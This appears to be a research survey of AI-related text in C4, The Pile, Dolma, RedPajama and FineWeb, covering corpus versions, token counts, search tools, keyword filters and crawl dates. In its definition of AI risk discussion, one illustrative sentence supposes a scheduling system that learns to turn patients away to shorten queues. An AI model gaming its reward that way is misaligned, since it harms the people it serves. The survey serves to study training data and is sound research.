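# AI-related text in five open training corpora: C4, The Pile, Dolma, RedPajama and FineWeb

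## The five corpora and the three kinds of AI-related text

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text a language model first learns from. Most AI companies keep theirs secret, but C4, The Pile, Dolma, RedPajama and FineWeb are five of the best-known corpora that the public can download and search, and many open models were trained on them. All five contain text about artificial intelligence: novels with robots in them, essays on whether an AI could escape human control, and chats between people and machines. The amounts differ because the corpora's makers collected text at different times and from different sources, and removed different parts of it. These differences could affect the models if, as one hypothesis holds, a model's idea of how an AI behaves comes partly from the text about AIs in its training data.

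### Basic terms

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right piece more likely. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the stage in which a model picks up the structure of language and broad knowledge about the world. The result is a base model, which continues any text it receives and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The distinction between base models and models trained as assistants has recently blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a base model that went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining and then another 100 billion of "midtraining", which deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning.

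A token is a word or word fragment that a model reads as a single unit. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in where they split it, so a corpus's size in tokens depends on the tokenizer. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 156 billion tokens in C4. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) later included practically the same text in its own corpus, Dolma. The dataset page, AI2's *Dolma* (2023), lists that text at 198 billion tokens, counted with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models. This is 27% more tokens for practically the same text, which makes any rate per billion tokens correspondingly lower.

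Common Crawl is a non-profit that has been copying pages from the public web since 2007. It releases them in dated batches, called snapshots, and had released 100 by the time Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues wrote *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). Crawling the web at that scale takes a lot of money and engineering, so corpus makers usually start from Common Crawl, and all five corpora draw on it.

### The corpora and their versions

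Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", for *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The study compared many ways of pretraining a model and then adapting it to particular tasks, and experiments of that size needed hundreds of gigabytes of clean English text. It produced the T5 models. A follow-up paper, *mT5* (2020), lists their sizes as 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and describes C4 as about 750 gigabytes of text.

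C4 comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Google published scripts for rebuilding it, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues released a public copy in three versions. C4.EN, the English version with every filter applied, is what people normally mean by "C4". It has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. A looser version keeps pages that contain words from a blocklist, and has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (not to be confused with the Llama figure above). The third version applies only the language filter, and has 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens.

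EleutherAI, an open research group, aimed for variety instead. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) argued that more diverse training text helps a model handle more subjects. They assembled 825 GiB (about 886 gigabytes) of text from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, code, film subtitles, chat logs and the Enron emails. Filtered Common Crawl pages make up only 18% of the bytes. GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the Pythia models were trained on The Pile.

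Three of The Pile's sources are collections of books. PG-19 holds Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, and BookCorpus2 holds books by authors who had not yet found a publisher. Books3 is far bigger than the other two combined, with 101 GiB of published fiction and non-fiction books from a copy of a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues included it partly because books help a model write coherent stories.

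Books3 is also why The Pile and RedPajama each exist in two forms. Most of its books are under copyright, and Kandpal and colleagues note that takedown notices under US copyright law later targeted The Pile. RedPajama originally included a copy of Books3, but Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) write in *RedPajama* that they "took it down due to copyright issues". AI2 never used Books3, and Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) say in *Dolma* that they avoided it because of the court cases around it.

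A figure for The Pile or RedPajama therefore needs a note on which form was counted. Sometimes a paper's results indicate the form. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that the longest document in both The Pile and RedPajama was the same 28-million-token encyclopedia from Books3, so their RedPajama figures describe the older form. Models trained on the full Pile were also trained on Books3, regardless of what a new download of the corpus contains.

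RedPajama began in 2023 as an attempt by a group around the company Together AI to rebuild the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had described that year but not released. The result, RedPajama-1T (or V1), has 1.2 trillion tokens in seven parts: Common Crawl, C4, GitHub, books, arXiv papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The group and Oak Ridge National Laboratory then trained the RedPajama-INCITE models, one with 3 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens and one with 7 billion on about a trillion. The larger model scored somewhat below LLaMA. Weber and colleagues suspect that their hardware and gaps in Meta's description were responsible. Because of those gaps, RedPajama-1T is a good but inexact guide to LLaMA's training data.

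RedPajama-V2 shares little with the first RedPajama except the name. It is all web text, from 84 Common Crawl snapshots, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The raw collection has 123.7 trillion tokens. Its makers attached 46 quality measures to documents and left the filtering to the user. Keeping only the better-scoring documents, and one copy of each, leaves 30.4 trillion tokens, of which 20.5 trillion are English. The amount of AI fiction in RedPajama-V2 therefore depends on which filter is used.

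Dolma is AI2's corpus, first released in August 2023. Soldaini and colleagues wanted to make it possible to study how training text shapes a model, at a time when the leading companies disclosed almost nothing about theirs, and they aimed for two to three trillion tokens because the existing open corpora with a mix of sources were too small. Dolma is English only. It has gone through several versions, and the models differ accordingly:

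- v1.5 (October 2023), roughly 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B learned from this version, and OLMo-7B from a 1.9-trillion-token sample of it.
- v1.6 (January 2024), the version that the Dolma paper describes. It is v1.5 with some further removal of repeated text.
- v1.7 (April 2024), which added sources and stricter filters. OLMo-7B-v1.7 learned from it.

The changes are substantial. An early version of the web page for AI2's *Dolma* listed no Reddit text, while v1.6 has 89 billion tokens of it. Version 1.7 added Stack Exchange, arXiv, news, a second large web corpus and Flan, a collection of instructions with example answers. Flan matters for any search for dialogue because it is assistant-like text in what is nominally a pretraining corpus.

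FineWeb is the newest of the five corpora and, apart from RedPajama-V2, which is raw, the closest to a finished web corpus on a very large scale. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released it in 2024 to narrow the gap between what companies and the public know about preparing such data. It has 15 trillion tokens of English web text from 96 snapshots. FineWeb-Edu is the 1.3 trillion tokens of it that a classifier rated as highly educational. The classifier probably removed a larger share of novels than of lecture notes. To choose their filters, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 test models of 1.71 billion parameters each. Within an experiment, the models differed only in their training data, so they are unusually well suited to comparison, though small. Hugging Face also used FineWeb-Edu in training SmolLM, its family of small language models.

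The five corpora share some of their text. RedPajama-1T includes all of C4, and Dolma includes a re-filtered copy of it. RedPajama's copy of Books3 came from The Pile, and the arXiv and Stack Exchange text in Dolma v1.7 came from RedPajama. An essay about AI that was on an ordinary web page in April 2019 could easily be in four of the five.

In 2026 these corpora serve mostly for research, where familiarity and good documentation matter more than recency. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), for example, tests a method for choosing the proportions of a training mix on models of 150 to 530 million parameters, using C4 as one of five sources alongside Reddit, arXiv, Stack Exchange and mathematical code. New open models have successor corpora to draw on. AI2 has moved on to Dolma 3, a 6-trillion-token mix from a pool of 9 trillion, which Ettinger and colleagues extended with a large new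 collection of academic PDFs. EleutherAI and partners followed The Pile with the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences, and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T. Because of this licence rule, and because its historical books are largely pre-1929, the Common Pile must hold very little modern science fiction. Hugging Face planned to keep adding new snapshots to FineWeb, so any figure for FineWeb needs a date.

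### Where the text comes from

The makers document the source mix, the share of a corpus that comes from each type of source, better than almost anything else about these corpora. The table gives these shares as percentages of tokens. "Stored" is the mix on disk. "As trained" is the mix used in training when the makers repeat some sources and use only part of others.

| Corpus and version | Web | Books | Reddit and other forums | Academic papers | Wikipedia | Code | Other |
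|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 English | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Pile, stored | 28.1 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 22.0 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| The Pile, as trained | 22.6 | 12.9 | 7.7 | 28.8 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| The Pile, as trained, without Books3 | 25.2 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 32.1 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 17.0 |
| Dolma v1.6, stored | 81.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 13.4 | 0 |
| Dolma v1.7, stored | 78.9 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
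| Dolma v1.7, as trained | 70.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| RedPajama-1T, with Books3 | 87.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0 |
| RedPajama-1T, without Books3 (estimate) | 88.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| RedPajama-V2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues give The Pile's composition in bytes, so the figures in the Pile rows were calculated by multiplying each source's bytes by the tokens per byte they report for it. The conversion matters because code and mathematical papers have many more tokens per byte than prose. Books, for example, are 15.0% of The Pile's training bytes but 12.9% of its training tokens. In these rows, "Forums" means Stack Exchange, Hacker News and the Ubuntu chat logs, and "Other" includes court opinions, patents, subtitles, parliamentary debates and mathematics problems.

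Oversampling explains the gap between the two main Pile rows. One pass through The Pile includes most of the academic papers twice and Wikipedia three times, but the code and the Common Crawl pages only once. Gao and colleagues repeated the text they thought was better to give it more weight. The copies are in the files themselves, so a search of the corpus can return the same passage two or three times. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of The Pile's documents are duplicates.

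By contrast, the Dolma v1.7 page lists Common Crawl and C4 at half their stored size, Wikipedia at double, and everything else at full size. Those proportions add up to 1,645 billion tokens, but AI2 states a total of 1,715 billion. Including all of C4 would roughly account for the difference. The shares in the table use the listed proportions, and counting C4 in full would change none of them by much more than a percentage point.

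The last RedPajama-1T row is an inference. The published count for books is 26 billion tokens. PG-19, the only book source left after the withdrawal, has about 3 billion tokens in The Pile's version, so the published count must still include Books3. Without Books3, books make up roughly 0.3% of the corpus, which is close to Dolma's share. Of the five corpora, then, only the full Pile has a large share of modern published books.

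The "web" column records only where the makers got a text, and a web page can contain any kind of writing. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest website in C4 is Google's patent archive, with newspapers, Wikipedia and the book-sharing site Scribd also in the top 25. FineWeb has a zero under "forums" because nobody added a forum archive to it, but plenty of forum threads and amateur stories can still come in through the crawl. The Pile's OpenWebText2, which the table counts as web, consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up, without the Reddit discussion itself.

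A small share of a large corpus can also be a lot of text. Books are 0.2% of Dolma v1.6, which is still 6 billion tokens. If one in ten thousand FineWeb tokens came from robot stories, the corpus would contain 1.5 billion tokens of them. For a model trained on a fixed number of randomly sampled tokens, the relevant figure is the share, but someone who wants to extract all the AI fiction from a corpus needs to know the amount.

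### Three kinds of text, and a fourth to keep apart

AI fiction means stories, including film scripts, in which an artificial mind, robot or computer is a character. An invented example is "Unit Nine had switched off the greenhouse lights again, and this time it had locked the door." The machine need not be hostile, so a story about a patient household robot also counts. A review of a robot film does not count, although a search for the word "robot" will find it.

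AI risk discussion is non-fiction about AI systems causing harm, escaping control or pursuing goals that nobody intended. An example is "If we reward the scheduling system for short queues, it may learn to turn patients away." News reports, encyclopedia entries, blog posts and papers can all contain such discussion. An essay that dismisses these risks also counts, because it has to describe them.

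Human–AI dialogue is text in which a person and an AI system exchange turns, whether the exchange is real or invented. For example, a blogger might ask a chatbot if a tomato is a fruit, quote its reply ("As an AI language model, I have never eaten one, but botanists would say yes") and then argue with it. The reply opens with an assistant phrase, a stock self-description by a chatbot. Searching for such phrases is easy, but it misses dialogue with older chatbots and also returns jokes and generated product reviews that nobody read before posting. Conversation between people, which is common in The Pile's chat logs, does not count as human–AI dialogue, so a corpus can contain a great deal of conversation but very little of this kind.

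AI research text is the technical literature, with sentences such as "We fine-tune the encoder for three epochs, and accuracy rises by two points." The case for separating it from risk discussion is stronger than the case for merging them, although safety research is also research and the border is hard to draw. Most AI papers treat a system as a piece of engineering, not as something that wants, deceives or escapes. They also use alarming words in harmless senses. An "attack" may be a few altered pixels, and an "agent" may be a program that plays Pong. Academic papers make up 29% of the text a model trains on in The Pile, so merging the two categories could make the corpus appear heavily focused on dangerous AI merely because it contains arXiv. A paper that does discuss how a system might cause harm or escape control is classed as risk discussion, wherever it was published.

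The categories overlap in other places. A novel in which a passenger argues with the ship's computer is both AI fiction and human–AI dialogue, so adding the categories' shares would count it twice.

The unit of measurement can also change the ranking of the corpora. Document share is the percentage of documents that meet a criterion, while a rate per billion tokens counts how often a string occurs in every billion tokens. The average Books3 document is about 124 times as long as the average Common Crawl page in The Pile. Ten novels about robots therefore contain far more text about robots than ten blog posts do, but both sets add the same amount to document share.

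## What has been counted so far

No published study has used one method to count AI fiction, AI risk discussion or human–AI dialogue in all five corpora. Researchers have measured other properties of these corpora, and some have built search tools that would help with such a count. The closest available figure comes from a different web corpus, in which a list of AI-related keywords flagged 9.30% of the data, but it is a limited guide to how common AI risk discussion is.

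### General comparisons and search tools

Elazar and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and the first RedPajama. They did not cover Dolma, which was still being built, or FineWeb, which did not exist yet. Their software counts items such as documents or web domains by splitting a corpus into pieces, counting the items in each piece and adding up the results. It can also search an index for a phrase and return the documents that contain it, along with their number.

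The sixteen analyses cover topics such as document length, duplicates, leaked test questions, personal information and toxic language, but none deals with AI as a theme. A researcher could use the search index to count the documents in C4 that mention robots, but Elazar and colleagues used it to look for test questions.

*What's In My Big Data?* searched for personal information, including email addresses, using the same pattern in every corpus it covered, and then checked a sample of the matches by hand, usually 100. All of the sampled email matches in RedPajama were real addresses, but only 43% of those in The Pile were. Correcting for this reduced The Pile's count from 46.2 million to 19.9 million, which put it below RedPajama's 35.2 million. Keyword searches for AI text would probably be just as uneven in accuracy. In The Pile's court opinions, for example, an "agent" is usually a person.

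Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built Infini-gram, a faster but more limited tool that returns the exact number of times a string of tokens occurs in a corpus, however long the string is. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. With letters in place of tokens, the sorted list for "banana" is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last of them to know that "ana" occurs twice. This takes few steps even in a huge corpus. In RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

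Infini-gram's documentation page, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes for C4, The Pile, the first RedPajama and Dolma v1.7, but none for FineWeb or RedPajama-V2. The reason may be size, since an index needs 7 bytes per token and one for FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would take up about 105 terabytes. Infini-gram's *Changelog* records the Dolma v1.7 index in June 2024 and the end of the v1.6 index that July, so older and newer infini-gram counts for "Dolma" may cover different versions of the corpus.

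The *API Endpoint* of Infini-gram mini, a newer version of infini-gram, lists only one of the five corpora, The Pile. It also lists seven raw Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025 and DCLM, a filtered Common Crawl corpus. Infini-gram mini matches characters and distinguishes capitals, so a search for "robot" finds "robots" and "robotics" but not "Robot". The older version matches whole tokens, so whether "robot" also finds "robots" depends on how the tokenizer splits the longer word.

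Both tools are good for fixed strings such as "HAL 9000", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but much worse for themes. The older version accepts combinations like "robot AND dangerous", but only if the two terms are within 100 tokens of each other by default, or 1,000 at most. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, it estimates the count from a sample. According to the documentation, even a combination as ordinary as "birds AND oil" can return a count of zero.

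### The keyword list behind the 9.30% figure

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a list of terms to find AI-related documents in 500 billion tokens of DCLM. They removed these documents so they could compare a model trained on ordinary web text with one trained on text that hardly mentions AI. The list flagged 9.30% of this pretraining data and 7.88% of a smaller midtraining collection.

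The list has 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | on its own |
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | on its own |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | on its own |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | on its own |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | with a term from one of the four categories below |
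| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | with an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | with an intelligent entity |
| Extinction-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | with an intelligent entity |
| "Negative" nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | with an intelligent entity |

One term from the first four categories is enough to flag a document. For the other five categories, the program looks for a mention of an intelligent entity and then for a negative term. The two can be anywhere in the document, and capitalization doesn't matter.

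To test the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand, mainly DCLM pages with science-fiction terms, posts from the forum LessWrong and AI safety literature. Of these, 230 were about misaligned AI or, more broadly, about intelligent non-human beings in conflict with humans. They wanted a list that caught all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The 9.30% figure therefore depends partly on the ceiling they chose, since a 5% ceiling would have required a different list.

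The figure overstates AI risk discussion, most obviously because much of the text the keyword list matches is ordinary AI research and AI news. Machine-learning terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominate the 20 keywords that triggered the filter most often. The count includes text such as a tutorial on training a spam filter or a news item about OpenAI's new office.

The two-stage rule accounts for most of the flagged documents and is very loose. A review that calls a robot vacuum cleaner "dangerous" on stairs would meet it, as would a school newsletter that mentions the robotics club's robot and the football team's goals.

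Some of the terms have other meanings. "Transformers", one of the top 20 keywords, can refer to a type of neural network, electrical equipment or a series of toys. The top 20 also includes the pairs "agents" with "risk" and "MI" with "risk". Tice and colleagues describe such terms as related to AI safety, but the first pair would also match a page about insurance agents, and the second a page about heart attacks, for which MI is the medical abbreviation. They report that the flagged text is mainly about science, software, military and government topics, and biology and ecology. The presence of biology and ecology suggests that such false matches are common.

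One of the flagged documents reproduced in the paper is a podcast transcript. Most of the passage advertises a free course on networking. The guest then says that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other human-like species of equal intelligence.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of documents that the list flags, and *e* the share of irrelevant documents that it flags by mistake. If the list catches every document with AI risk discussion, the true share *p* is

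p = (f − e) / (1 − e)

With the flagged share *f* at 9.30%, the true share is 4.5% if the false-alarm rate *e* is 5%, 1.4% if *e* is 8%, and 0.3% if *e* is 9%. Tice and colleagues give no value for *e*, but they say they accepted many false alarms to be sure of removing nearly all AI text. That was reasonable for their experiment, but it leaves the share of AI risk discussion in DCLM at almost anything below about 9%.

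The list probably misses some documents too. Its recall was measured on the same 230 documents it was designed to catch, and many of those were found by searching for science-fiction terms. It could miss a story about a machine called Unit Nine that never uses a word like "robot" or "AI". For AI risk discussion, though, the false alarms must far outnumber the misses.

It is also slightly unclear what the percentages measure, because the paper refers to "data". The removal left 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens, a loss of exactly the stated 9.30%, which suggests a share of tokens. But it left 46.6 billion of the 50 billion midtraining tokens, a loss of 6.8%, not the stated 7.88%.

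One also cannot apply the 9.30% directly to the five corpora, because longer documents are more likely to contain both a term for an intelligent entity and a negative term. The list would flag a novel from Books3 if "robot" appeared in the first chapter and "evil" in the last. By infini-gram's counts, the average DCLM document has about 1,470 tokens and the average C4 document about 540, so the list would probably flag a smaller share of C4 even if AI made up the same fraction of the text in both corpora. C4 is also from April 2019, when Anthropic did not exist and few web pages mentioned RLHF, a method for training chatbots with human feedback.

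### How units change the result

Even a good search of the five corpora would give results that depend on the units used for counting. The table shows the sizes that Elazar and colleagues and infini-gram give for the same corpora. Elazar and colleagues split text by a Unicode standard that roughly separates words and punctuation marks, while infini-gram uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2, which often cuts a word into several pieces.

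| Corpus | Documents (millions) | Unicode tokens (billions) | Llama 2 tokens (billions) | Documents with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 | 153.6 | 198.1 | 0% |
| The Pile | 211 | 285.8 | 383.3 | 66% |
| RedPajama-1T | 930 | 1,023.9 | 1,385.9 | 49% |
| Dolma v1.7 | 3,403 | no figure | 2,604.6 | no figure |

For The Pile, both sources counted the same 210,607,728 documents, but one token count is 34% higher than the other. A phrase that occurs 10,000 times in The Pile has a rate of 35.0 per billion tokens by the lower count and 26.1 by the higher. This difference matters little when every corpus goes through the same tokenizer, but it distorts comparisons that combine figures from different papers. For example, a phrase that is equally common in C4 and The Pile by the Unicode count will seem 29% more common in The Pile if its rate there is per Unicode token and its rate in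 C4 is per Llama 2 token.

Raw counts are a poor way to compare corpora of different sizes. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched for phrases such as "the chatbot said" and found 1,415 matches in Dolma v1.7 and 138 in The Pile. Dolma's count is about ten times as high, but the corpus is almost seven times as large. Dolma has 0.54 matches per billion Llama 2 tokens and The Pile has 0.36, so the phrases are only about one and a half times as common in Dolma.

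Duplicates complicate document shares. Mostly because of oversampling, about 138.7 million of The Pile's 210.6 million documents have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. Those 138.7 million documents contain only 64.6 million different texts, which leaves about 136.5 million different texts in the whole corpus. Now suppose that The Pile contains 100,000 different essays about AI:

- If each essay occurs once, the essays are 0.047% of all documents.
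- If they come from a source that occurs three times, they are 0.142%.
- If the researcher first removes all copies from the corpus, they are 0.073%.

The figure that includes duplicates is the right one for predicting what a model learned from The Pile, since the duplicates were in its training data. The figure without them is better for judging how much distinct writing about AI the corpus has. In RedPajama, many of the duplicates are nearly empty database entries about plant names, one of which occurs 213,922 times. These entries add very few tokens, but each counts as a document, so they lower the document share of everything else.

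Elazar and colleagues write that arxiv.org is responsible for more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama, but the accompanying chart counts tokens. ArXiv papers make up only about 2.3% of RedPajama-1T's tokens. The 12% probably covers only the parts of the corpus that have web addresses attached, which seems to exclude most of the Common Crawl text. Using the 12% figure to estimate the amount of AI research in RedPajama would give a result about five times too high.

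### A dialect count as a model

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) applied one method to all five corpora, but to measure African American Language rather than AI-related text. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. ("He be driving", for example, describes a habit.) The study estimated how many documents in 12 corpora contain it by running the same classifier on each corpus and counting a document if African American Language was its most likely label. For most corpora, the researchers processed everything available. For the four largest, including FineWeb and RedPajama-V2, they took samples of 250 gigabytes and calculated 99% confidence intervals.

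| Corpus | Documents with African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 (sample) | 0.18% ± 0.09 |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% ± 0.005 |
| RedPajama-1T, without copyrighted parts | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because its makers selected educational pages. The other corpora range from 0.007% to 0.18%. There is no table like this for AI-related text, with one definition, one unit and a stated margin of error where the researchers used a sample. The two rows for C4 also show the effect of a single filter, the blocklist.

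The study also shows that a classifier can be wrong about most of the texts it scores highest. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it had given 90% or more. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. Film listings and shop pages for toy robots could similarly mislead a classifier for fiction about AI.

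Two of the rows are also hard to reconcile with other numbers. RedPajama-1T includes C4, where the classifier found 280,604 documents with African American Language, yet Deas and colleagues list only 63,189 for all of RedPajama-1T. The documents from C4 alone should bring its share to about 0.03%, four times the published figure. For RedPajama-V2, Deas and colleagues list 684,099 such documents in a sample of 176 million, which is 0.39%, not the published 0.18%. Perhaps they averaged over parts of the sample. Overlap between corpora helps catch problems like this. For example, if a search finds fewer robot stories in RedPajama-1T than in C4, something must have gone wrong.

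Work from 2026 has not produced such a table for AI themes. Some of it measures text written by AI, such as a chatbot's soup recipe, rather than text about AI, such as a human author's novel about robots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. It corrects the raw share of flagged pages for the detector's known error rates, and a count of AI themes should do the same. Without the correction, the detector found substantially more AI text on pages from before 2022, when there can have been very little.

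*IdeaLens* (2026) comes closer to providing the material for a count. It uses about a million FineWeb documents already labeled by format and topic, including more than 47,000 pieces of creative writing. Someone could search those for stories with an artificial character, but the result would not show what share of FineWeb such stories make up, because the collection includes only documents of at least 500 words in eight formats.

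A proper estimate would need a random sample from each corpus, but not an enormous one. If one document in a thousand were AI fiction, a sample of a million documents would contain about 1,000 such stories, with a sampling error of around 6% of the estimate in either direction. The classifier's mistakes would cause far more error. The email search had a precision of 100% in RedPajama but 43% in The Pile, so people would have to check some matches by hand in each corpus.

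## Crawl dates and text extraction

Until someone makes such a count, the firmest evidence about AI-related text in these corpora comes from when and how their makers collected the pages. C4, for example, has no pages about ChatGPT because its collection ended in April 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

### A timeline of the five corpora

Public writing about AI changed a great deal in the years when these corpora appeared. OpenAI presented GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Two widely reported warnings followed in 2023. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May many leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The table shows which corpora could contain discussion of each of these events.

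| Corpus | Text collected | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | 2023 risk statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | no | no | no |
| The Pile | up to 2020 | barely, if at all | no | no |
| RedPajama-1T | several snapshots, up to 2023 | yes | a few months at most | barely, if at all |
| RedPajama-V2 | 84 snapshots, published October 2023 | yes | yes | possibly |
| Dolma v1.6, web pages | probably January 2020 to February 2023 | yes | about two months | no |
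| FineWeb, 2024 release | 2013 to April 2024 | yes | yes | yes |

Dolma's crawl dates depend on how its snapshot labels are read. AI2 describes the web pages as coming from "25 snapshots between 2020–05 to 2023–06". *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, gives this range as May 2020 to June 2023. But Common Crawl names its snapshots by year and week. C4's April 2019 snapshot is named 2019-18, and Penedo and colleagues mention one named 2023-50, which cannot be a month. Read as weeks, Dolma's dates run from about the end of January 2020 to early February 2023. Both risk statements were published between the two possible end dates, so the crawl would have caught them only if it ran until June.

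The Pile has no single end date because its sources stopped at different times. The European Parliament debates end in 2012, and the pages that Reddit users linked to run up to 2020. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on The Pile, so GPT-3 existed before they finished, but their sources may all have ended too early to include much discussion of it.

Most of a corpus can be much older than its end date. For example, about 14% of RedPajama-1T's tokens and 6% of Dolma v1.6's come from C4, so they date from April 2019 or earlier.

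FineWeb's text is also older than its end date suggests. According to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's report on how it built the corpus, the 96 snapshots start in 2013 and leave out three earlier crawls in a different format. Common Crawl usually releases a snapshot every one or two months, so only about 8 to 17 of the 96 can date from after ChatGPT's release. Hugging Face removed repeated pages only within each snapshot, so an essay about superintelligence from 2014 could appear in FineWeb dozens of times if it stayed online, while one from December 2023 could appear only a few times.

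Hugging Face has apparently extended FineWeb since the 2024 release. *mini fineweb edu*, a small dataset that seems to be a sample of FineWeb-Edu, includes a page of Arduino tutorials that Common Crawl fetched on 12 June 2025. A recent download of FineWeb therefore probably includes pages crawled up to at least the middle of 2025. It would have considerably more text about chatbots than the 2024 release, and more text written by them.

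### From web page to plain text

The crawl date limits what a corpus can contain, but a page that was online at the right time can still lose much of its text during extraction, the step that turns the page's file into plain text. The extraction program has to select which parts of the file to keep. For example, the file for a newspaper story about a hospital robot that hands out pills might also contain a menu with entries such as "Sport" and "Artificial Intelligence", an advertisement, a cookie notice and forty reader comments.

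Common Crawl offers each snapshot in two forms. WARC files hold the raw pages, including their HTML, and WET files hold plain text already extracted from them. The WET files take much less computation to use, but the extraction does little to separate a page's main text from its navigation menus. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists C4, RedPajama and Dolma as corpora built from WET files. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead says that Dolma uses an extractor called Resiliparse, but this is probably true only of its successor, Dolma 3.

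The Pile and FineWeb use text extracted from the raw HTML of Common Crawl pages because their developers thought the WET files contained too much menu text. For The Pile, Gao and colleagues used jusText, which classifies each block of a page by features such as its length and share of links. It favours full English sentences, so it might drop a chatbot transcript made up of very short turns. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used trafilatura. They trained test models on 28 billion tokens of either WET text or trafilatura output, with almost no other filtering, and the models trained on trafilatura output did better.

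Leftover menu text could inflate a keyword count. If every page of a newspaper's website has a menu entry called "Artificial Intelligence", a search of the WET text will find the phrase even in football reports. Later processing removes much of this text. For Dolma, AI2 deleted paragraphs that appeared on many pages, which removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and menus. C4's filters dropped lines that did not end in punctuation, and menu entries rarely do. The finished corpora should therefore differ less in how much menu text they contain than the raw files do.

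The choice of extractor also affects which pages get into a corpus. Li and colleagues extracted text from the same Common Crawl pages with Resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, then ran each version through the filters used for DCLM. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one.

One likely reason is that DCLM's filter keeps only the pages that a quality classifier ranks highest, so a page near the cutoff can pass with its menu removed and fail with the menu left in. Chance in the removal of duplicates explains little. The program may keep one of two nearly identical pages in one version and the other page in the next, but when Li and colleagues combined the three versions and removed duplicates again, the number of tokens fell by only 7–8%.

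The three versions produced 7-billion-parameter models with similar scores on the main set of benchmarks, between 41.2 and 42.6. Two corpora could therefore seem equally good to their makers and still contain largely different pages. Li and colleagues did not examine AI as a topic or test WET files, so the size of the effect on AI-related text is unknown. But given their result, one cannot assume that FineWeb and Dolma contain the same essays about AI just because both drew on the same snapshot.

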